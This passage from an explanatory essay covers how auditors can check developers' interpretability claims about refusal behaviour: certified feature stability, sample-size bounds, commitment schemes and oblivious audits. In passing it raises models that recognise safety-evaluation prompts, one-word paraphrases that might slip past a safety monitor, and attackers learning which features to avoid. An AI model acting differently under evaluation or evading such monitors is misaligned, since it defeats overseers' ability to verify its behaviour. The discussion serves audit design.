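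They build H from paraphrases. For each sentence, they replace words with synonyms or have a language model rephrase it, record the activations at one layer, and draw the smallest box containing all the activations. They prove that if their algorithm reports a limit δ for a box, the limit holds at every point in the box. The calculation takes a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. For GPT-2, the main step takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, far fewer than FlashProve handles for one request, so a developer could probably put it inside a cryptographic proof.

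The guarantee covers one layer at a time. It doesn't cover an untested paraphrase whose activations fall outside the box. To extend the guarantee to a whole model, the researchers would have to show that everything one block can output lies within the next block's box. The boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

A small δ also doesn't guarantee that the same features stay active, so Ladner and Althoff check that separately. They calculate the range of values each feature can take within the box. A feature is certain to stay among the K strongest if fewer than K others can reach its lowest value. Suppose K is 2, and feature A ranges from 5 to 7, B from 3 to 6 and C from 2 to 4. Only B can reach A's lowest value of 5, so A always stays in the top two. Both A and C can reach B's lowest value of 3, so B might drop out.

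At layer 6 of GPT-2, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to stay in the top 20, even after special training had cut the certified error by about 90%. This instability may come partly from GPT-2 rather than the autoencoder, since GPT-2's own next-token prediction changed for 21% of paraphrases that replaced a single word.

One of their examples shows that the researchers can't certify four biology features in Gemma 2 2B as stable within the box, but not that a synonym would fool a safety monitor. The prompt asks for a description of how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. After a one-word change, such as "someone" to "somebody", all four features seem to disappear from the model's eight strongest. But the researchers found this case by searching the box for the most damaging point, and there may be no actual sentence that produces those activations.

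### Statements that are too easy to prove

Suppose an auditor tests the refusal explanation on 10,000 prompts, 100 of which are harmful requests in disguise. The explanation correctly predicts the model's behaviour on the other 9,900 but is wrong about every disguised request. Its average error is 1%, so the developer can give a valid proof that the average error is below 5%, even though the explanation fails on the prompts that an attacker would use.

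If a group makes up a share p of the inputs, an average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/p within that group, or 100% if that is lower. With ε at 5% and p at 1%, the claim puts no limit on the error for disguised requests. The auditor could limit it to 5% by demanding an overall error of at most 0.05%, but it is easier to require a separate claim about the group. A random sample of 6,623 prompts would contain only about 66 disguised requests, enough to estimate their error to within about 20 percentage points. Getting within two points takes 6,623 disguised requests, so the auditor needs a separate pool of them.

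An explanation can also score well because the behaviour is rare. If the model refuses 1% of prompts, "the model never refuses" is right for 99% of prompts. The statement should therefore require the explanation to beat the best constant guess by a stated margin.

Circuits that aren't specific to the behavior they are meant to explain are harder to rule out. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components consist mostly of the same MLP blocks, whatever the task. Ablating these blocks does more damage than ablating a random set of the same size, so such a circuit could pass an ablation test for refusals while revealing little about refusals in particular. Circuits made of individual neurons differ from task to task, but they also differ between examples of the same task. An auditor could ask the developer to ablate the refusal circuit during an unrelated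 task as well, and accept the circuit only if this does much less damage than it does to refusals.

Explanations also need a length limit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. By the same reasoning, the entire model is a perfectly faithful circuit.

A developer that chooses the test inputs can make a poor explanation look good. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how a company could alter an audit dataset to make a model appear to meet a fairness standard, and how statistical tests might detect this. Even without manipulation, explanations can look faithful on the kind of examples that researchers used to find them and fail on others, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026). Inspecting the developer's pool of prompts may therefore not be enough, and the auditor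 should add some of its own.

### Fixing the explanation before the test

A developer that sees the test prompts before settling on an explanation can fit the explanation to them. In the extreme case, the explanation includes a list of the right answers, so it has no error on the test, but the list contains no information about any other prompt. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model refuses, the answers to 6,623 prompts take up only 828 bytes.

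Subtler fitting is harder to spot. An explanation of L bits is one of 2^L possible explanations, and the developer can pick whichever does best on the prompts it has seen. The auditor therefore needs a sample large enough to measure the error of all 2^L accurately at once. Multiplying the failure probability in Hoeffding's inequality by 2^L and solving for n gives

n = (L · ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2e²).

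With the same precision and confidence as before, even a 1,000-bit explanation would need about 873,000 prompts. If the developer commits to its explanation before the auditor draws the prompts, the test has to be accurate for only that one explanation. The term with L then disappears, so 6,623 prompts are enough for an explanation of any length.

The developer also has to commit to the weights, or it could change the model's answers instead. For providers that won't commit to the weights, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding which answers the auditor collects. The provider answers a large set of queries, and the auditor then collects some of the answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching database entries without revealing which ones.

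Suppose the provider answers 100,000 queries and the auditor uses 1,000 of them. A provider that knew which 1,000 the auditor would use could hide unfair treatment by falsifying, say, 50 answers. Without that knowledge, it would have to falsify about 5,000 to get the same effect. An auditor is more likely to discover 5,000 false answers later than 50.

Committing first doesn't help if the model can recognise a test. The classifiers that Slack and colleagues built recognised LIME's samples, and a language model could similarly recognise prompts that look like a safety evaluation. The pool should therefore include prompts that are hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

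### What the explanation gives away

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves, but a published explanation is part of that statement. Yadav and colleagues therefore promise only that their proof leaks nothing about the model beyond what its predictions and explanations already reveal.

An explanation can reveal much of a secret model. Suppose a bank's model is a weighted sum of 23 features, and each explanation lists the exact slope of the score for every feature. Those slopes are the weights, so a single explanation reveals all of them. A neural network has different slopes in different regions, so one explanation reveals less, but applicants who pooled theirs could reconstruct much of the model. LIME's five approximate coefficients reveal less per applicant.

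An explanation of refusals carries another risk, because attackers could learn from it which internal features to avoid activating. The developer could show the full explanation only to the auditor, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the explanation's hash with the proof. It could also hide the explanation from everyone and prove only that a committed explanation of a certain length has an error below 3%. But then no outsider could tell whether the explanation was vague, which would defeat much of the purpose of an audit.

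### What to settle before accepting a proof

Yadav and colleagues argue that trustworthy explanations have to be faithful, robust to attack and verifiable. Their protocol addresses only verifiability, and they call it complementary and necessary. This seems right, because a proof makes deception harder even if it can't rule it out. A bank that could otherwise invent an explanation has to build a deceptive model, find a convenient explanation method or persuade the auditor to accept a proof of a weak statement. A deceptive model takes effort to build, and the commitment ties the bank to that model's weights if a court later orders it to disclose them. The auditor can see the method and the statement in advance and object to either.

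Before the developer starts proving anything, the auditor should get agreement on these points:

1. The commitment to the model, its number format, and the evidence that customers get their answers from this version.
2. The behaviour that the explanation predicts, the rule for computing the prediction, and the maximum length of the explanation.
3. The method and all its settings, including the autoencoder and the type of ablation, and any other settings for which the developer must report results.
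4. The pool of prompts and who assembled it, with separate pools for the groups that matter most, such as disguised requests.
5. The allowed error for each group, and the simple guess that the explanation has to beat.
6. For a worst-case claim, the exact set of inputs or activations that it covers.
7. The order of events, with the weights and the explanation fixed before an outside seed selects the prompts, and a public record of every attempt.
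8. What the developer will disclose, and to whom.
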